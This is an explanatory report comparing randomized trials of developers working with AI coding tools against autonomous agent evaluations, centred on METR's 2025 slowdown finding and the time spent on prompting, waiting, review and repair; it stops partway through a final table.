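# Trials of People Working with AI and Tests of Agents Working Alone as Evidence of AI Capability

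## What does each kind of study measure?

Researchers use two main kinds of study to judge what AI agents can do. An agent is a language model that acts in steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. In a productivity trial, researchers randomly choose which people or tasks get AI help, then compare the time taken or the output with and without it. In an autonomous evaluation, an agent attempts tasks with no human help and researchers score the results. Most of the evidence comes from software development.

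In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published one study of each kind, and the results looked hard to reconcile. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated that an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet would succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that developers were slower with tools of that generation than without them.

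The slowdown is odd because the developers were free to ignore the AI, and an extra option shouldn't slow anybody down. Becker (2025) recalls in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, a talk about the two studies, that he at first suspected something was wrong with the experiment. METR compared the two results in its *Research Update* and guessed that automatic scoring accounted for part of the gap.

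Both results are from early 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) reported, in a February update on a later trial, that some developers attempted different types of task when they had agents. The puzzle comes from comparing two different quantities, so it doesn't depend on which model is newest.

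### The effect of allowing AI

When the outcome is time, a productivity trial estimates a ratio. Becker and colleagues define the percentage change in completion time as

$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[A]}{\mathbb{E}[B]} - 1$$

where A is the time a task takes if the person may use AI, B is the time it takes if they may not, and E stands for the expected value, meaning the average over the tasks that might come up. If tasks average 60 minutes without AI and 45 with it, S is −25%. A value of +100% means that work takes twice as long with AI allowed. Note the word "allowed". S averages over tasks on which people leaned heavily on an agent and tasks on which they never opened it, so it is the effect of having access.

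A person can do a task for the first time only once, so researchers can't measure how long the same first attempt takes both with and without AI. Instead, they randomize, tossing a fair coin for each task (or each person) to decide whether AI is allowed. The result of the toss doesn't depend on how hard the task is or how skilled the person is. With enough tosses, the two groups are alike on average, and a difference too large for chance comes from the AI. If people chose when to use AI, they might use it mostly for easy tasks, which would make AI look faster than it is. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out.

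The tasks also have to be defined before random assignment. Some earlier studies instead counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project that a maintainer reviews and may merge. A developer with AI might split one change into three pull requests and look three times as productive for the same work.

Policy writers often call these experiments human uplift studies. Uplift is how much more a person achieves, or how much faster they work, with AI than without it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the name a misnomer, since some of the studies find no improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says that a sound claim drawn from these studies should name the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, the human outcome, the alternative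 used for comparison and the period. The claim "Agents can't do an hour of real work" doesn't meet this standard because it names no human outcome, so a trial of developers can't show it directly.

### The chance that an agent succeeds alone

An autonomous evaluation estimates a probability:

$$p = P(\text{result meets the scoring rule} \mid \text{task set, model, tools, budget})$$

Everything to the right of the bar can affect p. A model needs software, called a scaffold or harness, to pass it instructions and carry out its actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the model and the harness together. The budget is a limit on time and on tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The same model can have a different p with another harness or a bigger budget.

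The scoring rule matters just as much. Algorithmic scoring uses automatic checks, such as whether code passes a set of tests. In holistic review, a person judges whether the work could be used as it stands. The same agent on the same tasks often has a much lower p under holistic review than under algorithmic scoring.

An agent with an overall success rate of 50% can be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Somebody who knew which tasks the agent does reliably could get far more out of it than its average success rate implies.

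METR's headline figure, the time horizon, is the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes people. This length indicates how hard the task is for people. It doesn't measure how long the agent takes, which is usually much less, or how much time a user would save.

Estimates of both quantities come with confidence intervals because researchers test only a sample of tasks, and a different sample would have given a different estimate. A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. These ranges can be very wide. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The intervals account only for sampling variation, so even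 a narrow one doesn't show whether the tasks resemble real work.

S is a ratio of human working times, while p is a success rate and doesn't include human time. METR notes that to convert one into the other, researchers would need to know how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking output and writing code by hand when they work with an agent of a given ability. Measuring that requires screen recordings or usage logs.

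### The two designs side by side

| | Productivity trial | Autonomous evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the task | Often the participants, from their own work; sometimes the researchers | The researchers, who need tasks they can score |
| Who supplies context | The person, from memory and as the work goes on | The written instructions and the files provided |
| What counts as done | The person is satisfied, or a reviewer accepts the work | The result meets the scoring rule |
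| Who catches errors | The person, at a cost in time | The agent, or nobody before scoring |
| What the comparison is | Similar work without AI | A fixed standard, often with human times as a scale |

Kwa and colleagues use "context" to mean information that experienced employees draw on but that the task description leaves out. A maintainer fixing a bug remembers similar bugs, knows where to look, and knows whether the project wants a quick patch or a thorough repair. In a trial, this knowledge makes the person fast without AI, and explaining it to an agent takes time. Evaluation designers mostly write tasks that don't need it. The people METR pays to time its tasks also lack it, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. A task that METR rates as an hour long may take much less time for someone who has worked on the code for years.

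The two kinds of study also count errors differently. If an agent working alone leaves one test failing, it scores zero under a pass-or-fail rule, the same as if it had written nothing. When a person works with AI, the person finds and fixes the fault, which adds a few minutes to the completion time. Because these fixes hide the agent's errors, a trial that records only completion times can't measure the agent's success rate.

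The designs also differ in autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) separates autonomy, the degree to which an agent acts without its user, from capability, how well it does on evaluations. An autonomous evaluation measures capability while holding autonomy fixed, with no human help. In a trial with free choice of tools, each user decides how much work to hand over to the AI, and may decide badly.

Neither design, in its basic form, compares a person using AI with the AI working alone. The forum post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes this comparison, among others, to find out where people no longer add anything. Without that comparison, a trial could show a large time saving in a field where the agent would have done just as well by itself, and the researchers could not tell.

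### Elicitation, training environments and the realism gap

Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools and computing budget. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns that without elicitation, evaluators can badly misjudge what a model can do. In an autonomous evaluation, the researchers do this work. METR, for example, tunes its agents on a small set of practice tasks before running the real ones. In a trial, the participants and whoever built their tools do most of it. Becker thinks this may partly explain the 2025 puzzle, since METR puts a lot of effort into elicitation and the code editor most developers used may not have gotten as much out of the same models.

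Developers also train agents on tasks that resemble evaluations. In a training environment, which is a simulated workspace, the model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and the training procedure makes the behaviour that led to a good score more likely. Code tests can easily be run millions of times, so coding suits this kind of training. Evaluations with automatic scoring have the same structure. METR points out that anything a program can grade can become a training environment, so evaluators who want scores that don't overstate real performance more or less have to build something more realistic than AI companies have built for training, which is hard.

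Agents may perform worse on real work because it differs from their training environments, a problem called the realism gap. Real tasks may be vague, give no clear sign of success, or depend on other people's work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) finds it unclear how relevant scores on existing benchmarks are to actual jobs, even as designers make the tasks longer and harder.

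Measuring the realism gap would require testing the same agent, working alone under the same scoring rule, on tasks that differ only in how closely they resemble its training. The two METR results from 2025 differ in much more than that, since one comes from people working with AI and the other from agents working alone. Comparing them therefore can't show how large the realism gap is, or even that it exists.

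### One task with two agents

In a hypothetical example, the maintainer of a billing program has to add a button that exports invoices to a spreadsheet. The task takes 60 minutes by hand, and two agents are available.

The first agent has a success rate of zero because the company writes its dates in an unusual order that the instructions don't mention, so one test always fails. The rest of the draft is sound. The maintainer spends 5 minutes on the prompt, 5 waiting, 10 reading the draft and 10 correcting the dates. The job takes 30 minutes in total, so S is −50%.

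The second agent passes all the tests in 80% of its runs. But its failures appear in a different place each time, and a wrong amount would go straight to a customer, so the maintainer checks every line. Prompting and waiting again take 10 minutes, and checking takes 45 minutes. One time in five, the maintainer finds a serious fault, discards the draft and does the job by hand.

Two terms help with the arithmetic. Overhead is human time that exists only because of the AI, spent on prompting, waiting and reviewing. Repair time is the human time needed to bring an agent's unfinished or faulty work up to standard. If the person repairs only the failed runs, then

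$$\text{expected time with AI} = \text{overhead} + (1 - p) \times \text{repair time}$$

For the first agent, which never succeeds, this gives 20 + 1 × 10 = 30 minutes, half the time the job takes without an agent. For the second, which usually succeeds, it gives 55 + 0.2 × 60 = 67 minutes, so S is about +12% and the job takes longer than it would without an agent.

Raising the second agent's success rate to 100% would barely help if the maintainer kept checking every line, because overhead would still take 55 of the 60 minutes. Checking less would help far more, but the maintainer would first need good reason to trust the agent. Becker suggests that people might need output to be correct 95 to 99% of the time before they could accept it without much checking. That range is a guess, and METR's trial didn't measure it.

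METR tested an agent roughly like the first one on real code. The agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 18 tasks from METR's trial and passed the tests in 38% of its runs. Reviewers then examined 15 of its pull requests and judged that none could be merged without changes. They estimated that repairs would take 42 minutes on average, on tasks that had taken the original developers an average of 1.3 hours. The agent's draft would therefore save time only if prompting, waiting and review took less than about half an hour. METR warns that the repair estimates are very rough, and the original developers did not help make them.

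## What have randomized trials of people with AI tools found?

The tasks in that test came from METR's early-2025 trial, which METR documented in unusual detail. The trial's finding that AI tools slowed programmers down needs explaining, because most earlier trials had found that such tools help.

### METR's early-2025 trial

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, a developer had worked on their project for five years and made about 1,500 commits (saved changes) to it. The average project was about ten years old and had more than 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

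Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, splitting anything longer than two hours into smaller pieces where possible. They then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After they made these forecasts, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked, or none. Otherwise, they could not use any generative AI, including autocomplete. For AI-assisted work, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These were among the best models available when the developers did most of the work, in February and March 2025.

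When developers were satisfied with a change, they submitted it as a pull request, which another contributor usually reviewed. The completion time included any further work the reviewer asked for, so the standard for finishing a task was stricter than passing a set of tests.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, and METR gives a 95% confidence interval of +2% to +39%.

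Simply dividing one average time by the other gives a larger slowdown, 34%. By chance, the coin tosses had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{AI}_i + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here T is the time that task i took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, T̂ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the remaining variation. The coefficient β therefore measures the effect of allowing AI among tasks that the developers expected to take equally long. A β of about 0.17 means 19% more time, because e to the power 0.17 is about 1.19. The forecasts can't bias the result because the developers made them before the coin toss.

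With only 16 developers in the trial, a few unusual people could have strongly affected the measured slowdown. When Becker and colleagues calculated the confidence interval by resampling developers as well as tasks, it came out somewhat wider. The standard interval already starts at a 2% slowdown, so the trial can't firmly rule out that AI made no difference. It is much better evidence against the large speedup that nearly everybody had expected.

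### Forecasts and impressions

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their completion time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that AI had cut it by 20%. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, gave them details of the design, and offered them money for accuracy. The economists predicted a 39% cut and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

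The developers were wrong about the effect of the tools, but they had a decent idea of which tasks would take long. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it.

People sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as people type, in which participants guessed that they had gained about 35% in speed but had gained more. People seem to misjudge their own speed in both directions, which is a good reason to time them.

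The wrong impressions also partly explain how an optional tool could slow developers down, since those who think it is saving them time have no reason to stop using it.

### Twenty-one possible causes

Becker and colleagues listed 21 features of the trial that might have caused the slowdown and checked each against screen recordings, surveys, interviews and subsets of the data. They found evidence that 5 contributed, evidence that 6 did not, and mixed or no evidence on the other 10. They warn that the subsets are too small for firm conclusions about any one cause.

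Over-optimism about AI is one of the five, and the forecasts above are the evidence for it. Another is the developers' familiarity with their projects. For the later half of the tasks, developers rated their experience with that type of work beforehand. AI slowed them down more on tasks where they rated their experience highly and on tasks they could do without looking much up. The interviews fit this pattern. A developer who had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when somebody saves a change, thought the task would have taken three hours more without AI. Another, talking about code they maintained, said there was "no way agent mode can do better than me."

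The third likely cause is the size and complexity of the projects. Developers said agents made strange edits in unrelated files, and one said the AI had introduced as many errors as it fixed during a big restructuring.

The AI's low reliability also seems to have mattered. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and they often spent time checking and testing a suggestion before rejecting it. One reported wasting at least an hour on an AI solution before throwing it away and doing the task by hand. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of the code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

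The last of the five is knowledge that nobody had written down. One developer explained that the model lacked information about what data the code would handle, so it couldn't identify an odd-looking line as necessary for compatibility with older versions.

These five causes overlap a good deal. Somebody who has spent five years on a huge, old project will know it well, including many things its documentation leaves out. The evidence on project size and unwritten knowledge comes mostly from interviews with the developers, who found these explanations convincing but had also mistakenly believed that AI was making them faster.

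Several of the ten unclear causes would weaken the result if they turned out to be important. Some developers said being in an experiment made them overuse AI, though those who reported using it normally were slower too. AI enthusiasts may have declined to take part. The tasks were shorter than the developers' usual work. Developers could choose the order of their tasks and might have saved the AI ones for when they were tired. They may have accepted slower work because it felt easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. Pull requests made with AI needed an average of 15 minutes of work after review, compared with 9 for the others, but that difference could be due to chance. Becker and colleagues also couldn't determine the contribution of skill with the tools, waiting for output, weak elicitation or an expanded scope of work.

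The six causes with evidence against them are mostly faults in the experiment:

- An unfamiliar code editor could have slowed people down, but developers who used similar editors with and without AI were 24% slower.
- Cheating was rare. Developers used AI in 3 of the 54 recordings where the rules forbade it.
- Developers who finished all their assigned tasks were 21% slower, so people dropping tasks doesn't explain the result.
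- The way of measuring time made little difference. Even extreme assumptions about pull requests that nobody had reviewed yet only moved the slowdown to 14% or 23%.
- Other statistical methods gave similar results.
- The models weren't outdated for the time.

Becker and colleagues say that their developers don't represent most software work, and that the results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They don't rule out gains from better prompting, more experience with AI, or newer models, and they estimate that AI sped up some of the 16 developers. They still take the slowdown as some evidence that AI is less capable in practice than benchmarks suggest, though a trial of people can't show that directly.

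### Why earlier trials found gains

In the Copilot trial, which Sida Peng and colleagues published in 2023, programmers wrote a very basic web server in JavaScript, and those with Copilot took 56% less time. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis et al., 2024) describes a trial at Google in which AI tools cut the time for a set task by about 21%, with large uncertainty. *Was LLMs beweisbar leisten, und wo die Belege aufhören* (Thomas, 2026), a German team lead's review of the evidence, reports that the trial's 96 developers averaged 96 minutes with AI and 114 without. Those averages differ by only 16%, so the 21% presumably includes a statistical adjustment. Paradis and colleagues warn that the effect may not carry over to other tools, later tools or work outside the lab.

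Researchers invented the task in both experiments, which can inflate the gain from AI. A toy web server resembles thousands of examples in a model's training data. The instructions contain everything needed for the task, so the model misses no context. No participant has years of experience with the code, so the people without AI are slower than a maintainer would be. In the Peng trial, participants could also see the tests that decided when they were done, so they didn't need to write code that another person would be willing to maintain.

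Synthetic tasks are informative about some real work, because plenty of real programming is small, new and well specified. Writing a short script for the first time may well resemble the work in the Peng trial more than the work in METR's. But the 56% figure is a poor guide to how much time a maintainer of a ten-year-old project would save.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui and colleagues, combines randomized trials of 4,867 developers doing real work at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers who used an AI autocomplete tool completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more. The 26% is an estimate for developers who actually used the tool, so it isn't quite comparable to METR's estimate of the effect of being allowed to use AI.

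The work here was real, but the outcome, a count of pull requests, wasn't fixed in advance. A field experiment by Gambacorta and colleagues found 55% more output, measured in lines of code. That measure may overstate the gain, because AI tends to write long-winded code.

METR's data show how much this choice can matter. With AI allowed, the developers wrote 47% more code per hour they had expected the task to take. That difference could be chance (p = 0.16), but a researcher who counted lines would have reported a big productivity gain, even though the tasks took 19% longer. Line counts don't show whether the extra code was useful tests, better documentation or padding.

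Even a real increase in code may not lead to more finished software. Two of the researchers behind the company trials later studied this with observational data. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that large gains on individual tasks translated only partly into released software. The number of new apps rose moderately, but total app usage didn't rise. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found something similar across 718 firms. Coding agents raised coding productivity, but code review took longer and more changes needed revision. Neither study assigned AI at random, so they are weaker evidence about causes than the trials. Still, they give a reason to expect larger effects when researchers count code than when they count products.

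Not every earlier trial found a gain. Thomas describes a three-week study of 106 developers at a large software company, which compared those new to Copilot with a control group and with longer-term users. The amount and speed of work didn't measurably change, yet 84% of the participants reported positive changes in their daily work. The study was too short and small to show that Copilot had no effect.

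### Trials of coding agents

The Copilot studies mostly tested autocomplete. Later trials gave people coding agents.

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of tool directly. The 20 participants were students who used GitHub Copilot regularly and had never used a coding agent. Each spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 with OpenHands, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in random order. They worked on similar problems with each tool, such as fixing a bug in an established code library or collecting and analysing data from the web. The researchers picked problems that existing agents hadn't solved alone.

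The students' solutions were correct 25% of the time with Copilot and 60% of the time with the agent. For the correct solutions, students spent an average of 25.1 minutes with Copilot and 12.5 with the agent. Including the time the agent spent working by itself, the total was 27.9 minutes, about the same as with Copilot. Whether the time this freed up counts as a productivity gain depends on whether students could do something useful while they waited.

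The success rates are better evidence than the times. The average time with Copilot comes from only about five solutions (a quarter of the 20 students), probably by the stronger students or on the easier problems. Three of the four researchers had ties to All Hands AI, the company that develops OpenHands. Since nobody worked without AI, the study can't show whether either tool was better than none.

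Trials from 2026 add evidence about what happens after the first task. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to use either a coding agent or a chatbot that would help only with general syntax, in snippets of up to five lines. Both tools used GPT-4.1. The students had 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page, and a language model graded the code against a hidden list of 15 requirements.

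Students who used the agent were faster and more accurate. But they did much worse on questions about their own code, and most of their advantage disappeared when everyone had to add features using only the chatbot. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse at extending them. A trial that stopped after the first task would have shown only the benefit. These drawbacks probably matter more to someone who maintains code for years than to someone making a one-off web page.

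Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a similar result from a randomized trial with 52 developers. AI assistance lowered comprehension scores, except when people used it to get explanations instead of having it do the work.

The student trial's result is also hard to compare with METR's because its agent was compared with a restricted chatbot, not with programmers working without AI. Balepur and colleagues chose this design partly because it is difficult to stop people from secretly using AI. The trial was published in July 2026 but used GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, so it provides little evidence about the agents people were using by then. METR ran a second trial with newer tools in late 2025 and found weak evidence of a speedup, but it considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

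*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026) is a far larger trial, held in August 2026. It randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian IT company to no AI, GitHub Copilot with a weaker Claude model, or Copilot with both that model and stronger Claude models. Participants worked in two blocks of three and a half hours, each with seven programming tasks, and hidden tests graded their code. The trial's registration describes the design but contains no results.

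### Do the differences between trials explain the spread?

The trials differ in their tasks, tools, comparison groups and outcomes, so their headline percentages don't all measure the same thing.

| Trial | Tools compared | Work | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot or no AI | Toy web server | 56% less time |
| Paradis and colleagues | Google's AI tools or no AI | One set task | About 21% less time |
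| Cui and colleagues | AI autocomplete or no AI | Ordinary company work | 26% more completed tasks |
| Becker and colleagues | Any AI or no AI | Real tasks in familiar projects | 19% more time |
| Chen and colleagues | Agent or Copilot | Set problems, partly in large code libraries | 60% correct, against 25% |
| Balepur and colleagues | Agent or restricted chatbot | Small web page | Faster and more accurate, with worse understanding |

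Chance alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because the two intervals don't overlap. Taking 19% more time per task means completing about 16% fewer tasks per hour, and METR's interval converts to roughly 2% to 28% fewer. The interval from the company trials runs from 6% to 46% more tasks.

Familiarity with the work is a plausible explanation. It fits both the contrast between METR's maintainers and participants who were new to their task and the pattern within METR's trial. But familiarity alone is hard to reconcile with the company trials, where developers doing their ordinary jobs, often on code they presumably knew, still completed more tasks with AI. Something else must also have differed, perhaps how researchers counted the output, how large the projects were, or how strict the reviewers were.

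The results also vary with project size and quality standards in the expected direction. The biggest time saving came from a tiny program that only had to pass some tests, and the slowdown came from enormous projects with demanding reviewers. But METR's trial combined expert developers, huge old projects, unwritten knowledge and high standards, while the Peng trial had none of these. No trial here changed one of these features and held the others fixed, so we don't know how much each contributed.

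The early trials disagree for reasons other than the model. The Peng trial found a gain with a much older tool than the one in METR's trial, which found a loss. Chen and colleagues also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the same spring as METR, and found that their agent helped. Newer models may still help METR's developers, and Becker and colleagues expect that more reliable ones could.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) notes that randomized field experiments have compared having access to AI with not having it, which doesn't separate the effect of one model from another. To do that, researchers would have to change the model while keeping the people and the work the same. The finding in the paper's title is a reason not to assume that a better benchmark score leads directly to more finished work.

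An AI tool's measured benefit could depend as much on the comparison group as on the model. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) summarizes an observational study in which coding agents greatly sped up work on projects that had no AI tools before, but brought minimal gains to projects that already used AI code editors.

Researchers also disagree about what to count. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the literature on AI coding assistants and found 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes. A typical study used about five. They conclude that AI assistants can support productivity, but that the evidence doesn't yet allow a simple answer for every setting.

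Familiarity, project size and quality standards together could plausibly explain why METR's result was so different. This remains a hypothesis, because the few trials differ from one another in more ways than there are trials to compare. The Indian trial should help isolate the effect of model strength, because it randomly assigns stronger and weaker models for the same tasks. It can't isolate the effect of familiarity with a codebase, because the tasks were new to all participants.

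## How do prompting, waiting and review time affect a trial's result?

A trial usually reports the total time each task took from start to finish. AI can reduce that total by saving work, but prompting, waiting and checking add to it. To find out why AI helped or hurt, researchers need to split the total into parts.

### Splitting up the time

The earlier formula added expected repairs to overhead. Splitting overhead into its parts gives the average time that a task takes with AI:

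$$T = p + w + r + (1 - q)f$$

From here on, p is prompting time, not the success rate. The other letters are w for waiting time that the person doesn't use for other work, r for review time, q for the chance that the output is usable as it stands, and f for the average repair time when it isn't.

AI saves time if T is smaller than H, the time the task takes without AI. That means

$$p + w + r < H - (1 - q)f$$

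The right-hand side is the time the job would take by hand minus the expected time spent repairing the agent's draft. The person saves time if getting and checking the draft takes less than that.

The speed-up is H/T. A perfect agent (q = 1) needs no repairs, so its speed-up is H/(p + w + r), the maximum for given values of p, w and r. If a one-hour task needs 5 minutes of prompting, 5 of waiting and 10 of review, the work can go at most three times as fast. A better agent raises this maximum only if people spend less time prompting, waiting or reviewing.

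The time a person can lose is also limited, because someone who finds a draft hopeless can delete it and do the job by hand, which makes f about equal to H. At worst, a single attempt takes roughly the time by hand plus the overhead, and each further attempt adds another round of overhead.

METR's August 2025 review of agent pull requests, described earlier, gives real values for most of these letters: H = 78 minutes, q = 0 and f = 42 minutes. The break-even overhead is therefore 78 − 42 = 36 minutes. METR didn't measure the overhead, so the table uses three assumed values. It also includes a hypothetical perfect agent for comparison.

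| Overhead | Time with METR's agent | Time with a perfect agent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 62 minutes (21% less) | 20 minutes (74% less) |
| 36 minutes | 78 minutes (no change) | 36 minutes (54% less) |
| 50 minutes | 92 minutes (18% more) | 50 minutes (36% less) |

The agent and its drafts are the same throughout the middle column. A trial whose participants needed 20 minutes of overhead would show a decent speedup, and one whose participants needed 50 minutes would show a slowdown about as large as METR's.

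The repair times are the least reliable input because they are rough estimates by outsiders who compared each draft with the finished human version. A maintainer might repair the code faster because they know it well, or slower because they notice more problems. Since q is zero here, each minute of error in f moves the break-even point by one minute.

Repair time also differed widely between drafts. METR estimated an average of 26 minutes for the 4 drafts that passed the original developers' tests, so the other 11 must have averaged about 48 minutes. If both groups of tasks took 78 minutes by hand, the break-even overhead was 52 minutes for the drafts that passed and 30 for the rest. Developers can't normally sort drafts this way, because the tests came from the finished human version and wouldn't exist yet.

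Developers do seem to have some idea in advance of where AI will save them time. In METR's trial, Becker and colleagues found that AI didn't slow developers down on tasks where they had forecast saving a third of the time or more, and that the slowdown grew steadily as the forecast savings shrank. So developers were too optimistic at every level of forecast, but their ranking of the tasks was useful.

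### Where the time went in METR's trial

In the example above, an overhead of about 51 minutes would reproduce the trial's 19% slowdown. This doesn't show that developers spent 51 minutes on overhead, because they worked back and forth with a code editor rather than just waiting for one finished draft. The trial's screen recordings are better evidence of how they spent their time.

METR staff labelled 143 hours of recordings by hand, at a resolution of about 10 seconds. They then dropped recordings that showed cheating, were broken for more than a tenth of their length, or differed in length by more than 20% from the time the developer reported. This left 74 recordings totalling 84 hours. Developers could use AI in 44 of these recordings.

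When developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and about 4% waiting for it, or roughly 11 minutes and 5 minutes of a task that takes two hours with AI. They also spent time prompting. Compared with developers without AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a somewhat larger share idle, with nothing happening on the screen. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* adds, from METR's chart, that developers with AI spent less time testing and more time managing their code editor.

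Reviewing and waiting took nearly as much time as the slowdown added, but they can't fully explain it. If a task takes 19% longer with AI, about 16% of the time spent on it is extra, or 19 minutes out of two hours. Reviewing and waiting add up to 13%, or about 16 minutes. Developers also saved some time on coding and searching, so something else must have used up those savings and a few minutes more. Prompting and idling are the obvious candidates. The gap is wider when METR measures time by the length of the recordings, which gives a slowdown of 25% and means about 20% of the time is extra.

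If the AI had responded instantly and nothing else had changed, developers would have been about 14% slower than without AI, instead of 19%. Removing all the reviewing and cleaning as well would have left them about 4% slower.

The idle time is hard to interpret. One developer said that he "spends time on Twitter" while the AI works, which is waiting even if it was labelled idle. Another said he never waited more than about 20 seconds. A still screen could also mean that the developer was thinking or had taken a break. If much of the idle time was waiting, the 4% figure for waiting is too low and faster models would have helped more.

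The labels also don't match the formula's variables. "Reviewing and cleaning" combines review with some of the repairs. When a developer gave up on the AI's code and wrote their own, that time appears as ordinary coding, but the formula would count it as repair. The recordings therefore give a fair estimate of w and a rough upper limit on r, but they don't give q or f. They also show only how developers divided their time, not whether any one activity caused the slowdown.

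### When somebody else does the review

The formula covers only one person's time, but in most companies a colleague reviews the code. In its trial, METR counted the time developers spent on changes that reviewers asked for, but not the reviewers' own time. If AI leads to more code or worse code, some of the extra work falls on reviewers, whose time isn't measured in a trial of individual developers.

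Chen and Stratton measured the effects of AI tools on whole companies in a study of 718 firms. Their data cover about 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from January 2021 to March 2026. Firms adopted AI tools at different dates, so Chen and Stratton compared changes at firms that had adopted them with changes over the same period at firms that hadn't yet. This method is sound if the firms would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because some firms take much longer than others to buy software, for reasons unrelated to growth.

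After firms adopted coding agents, their developers added 30% more lines of code, made 20% more commits and submitted 23% more pull requests. But when Chen and Stratton counted resolved items in Jira, a program that companies use to track tasks, they found only a small increase that could easily be due to chance. Their estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. They also predicted how long each item would take an engineer, and found no sign that the items had become bigger.

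They trace the gap to the longer reviews and more frequent revisions. Reviewers also left more comments. Reviews could have taken longer because reviewers put in more effort or just because pull requests waited longer in the queue, but the extra comments and revisions suggest that at least some of the increase was effort. Even if each review had taken no longer, 23% more pull requests would have meant 23% more reviewing.

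Earlier AI assistants, which mostly suggest code as people type, raised the number of pull requests by only about 5%, an increase that could be due to chance. Chen and Stratton describe the review bottleneck as a problem with agents. This makes sense because an agent can produce a large change that no human has thought through, while a colleague typing a bit faster makes little difference to a reviewer.

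The observational study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found the same pattern with larger numbers. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of releases by 30%. The researchers attribute the smaller rise in releases to the human steps that come after the code is written.

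These results may reflect a bottleneck, but some of the extra code may also have been of little use. The firm data are still compatible with an increase in finished work of up to 12%, which would be worth a lot to a large company. But a trial that stopped timing when a developer handed in a draft would have missed most of this, and would probably have reported a gain closer to the 20 to 30%.

### From a test score to a speed-up

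Many people would like to skip the trial and calculate the speed-up from an agent's test results, which are cheaper to get. Forecasters need some way to link the two. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, originally used METR's time horizons to predict when AI would become so useful for coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than the AI. It now says this method has huge weaknesses, including that nobody knows what time horizon such an AI would have. It is considering replacements, including the speed-up itself.

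The formula is hard to calculate because a test result gives only an estimate of q, often a generous one, and no information about p, r or f.

OpenAI researchers filled in the missing values with data and assumptions. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had AI models and experienced professionals do the same office tasks from 44 occupations, and asked other experts which result was better. On 220 of these tasks, they then calculated how long the work would take if an expert tried the model first and did the job by hand whenever the result wasn't good enough. In the letters used here, their formula is

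$$T = w + r + (1 - q)H$$

where q is how often experts preferred the model's work to the human's. The tasks took people 404 minutes on average, and experts needed 109 minutes to assess a model's work. The table shows the resulting speed-ups, where anything below 1 is a slowdown.

| Model | Preferred to the human | Ignoring review and failures | One try | Repeated tries |
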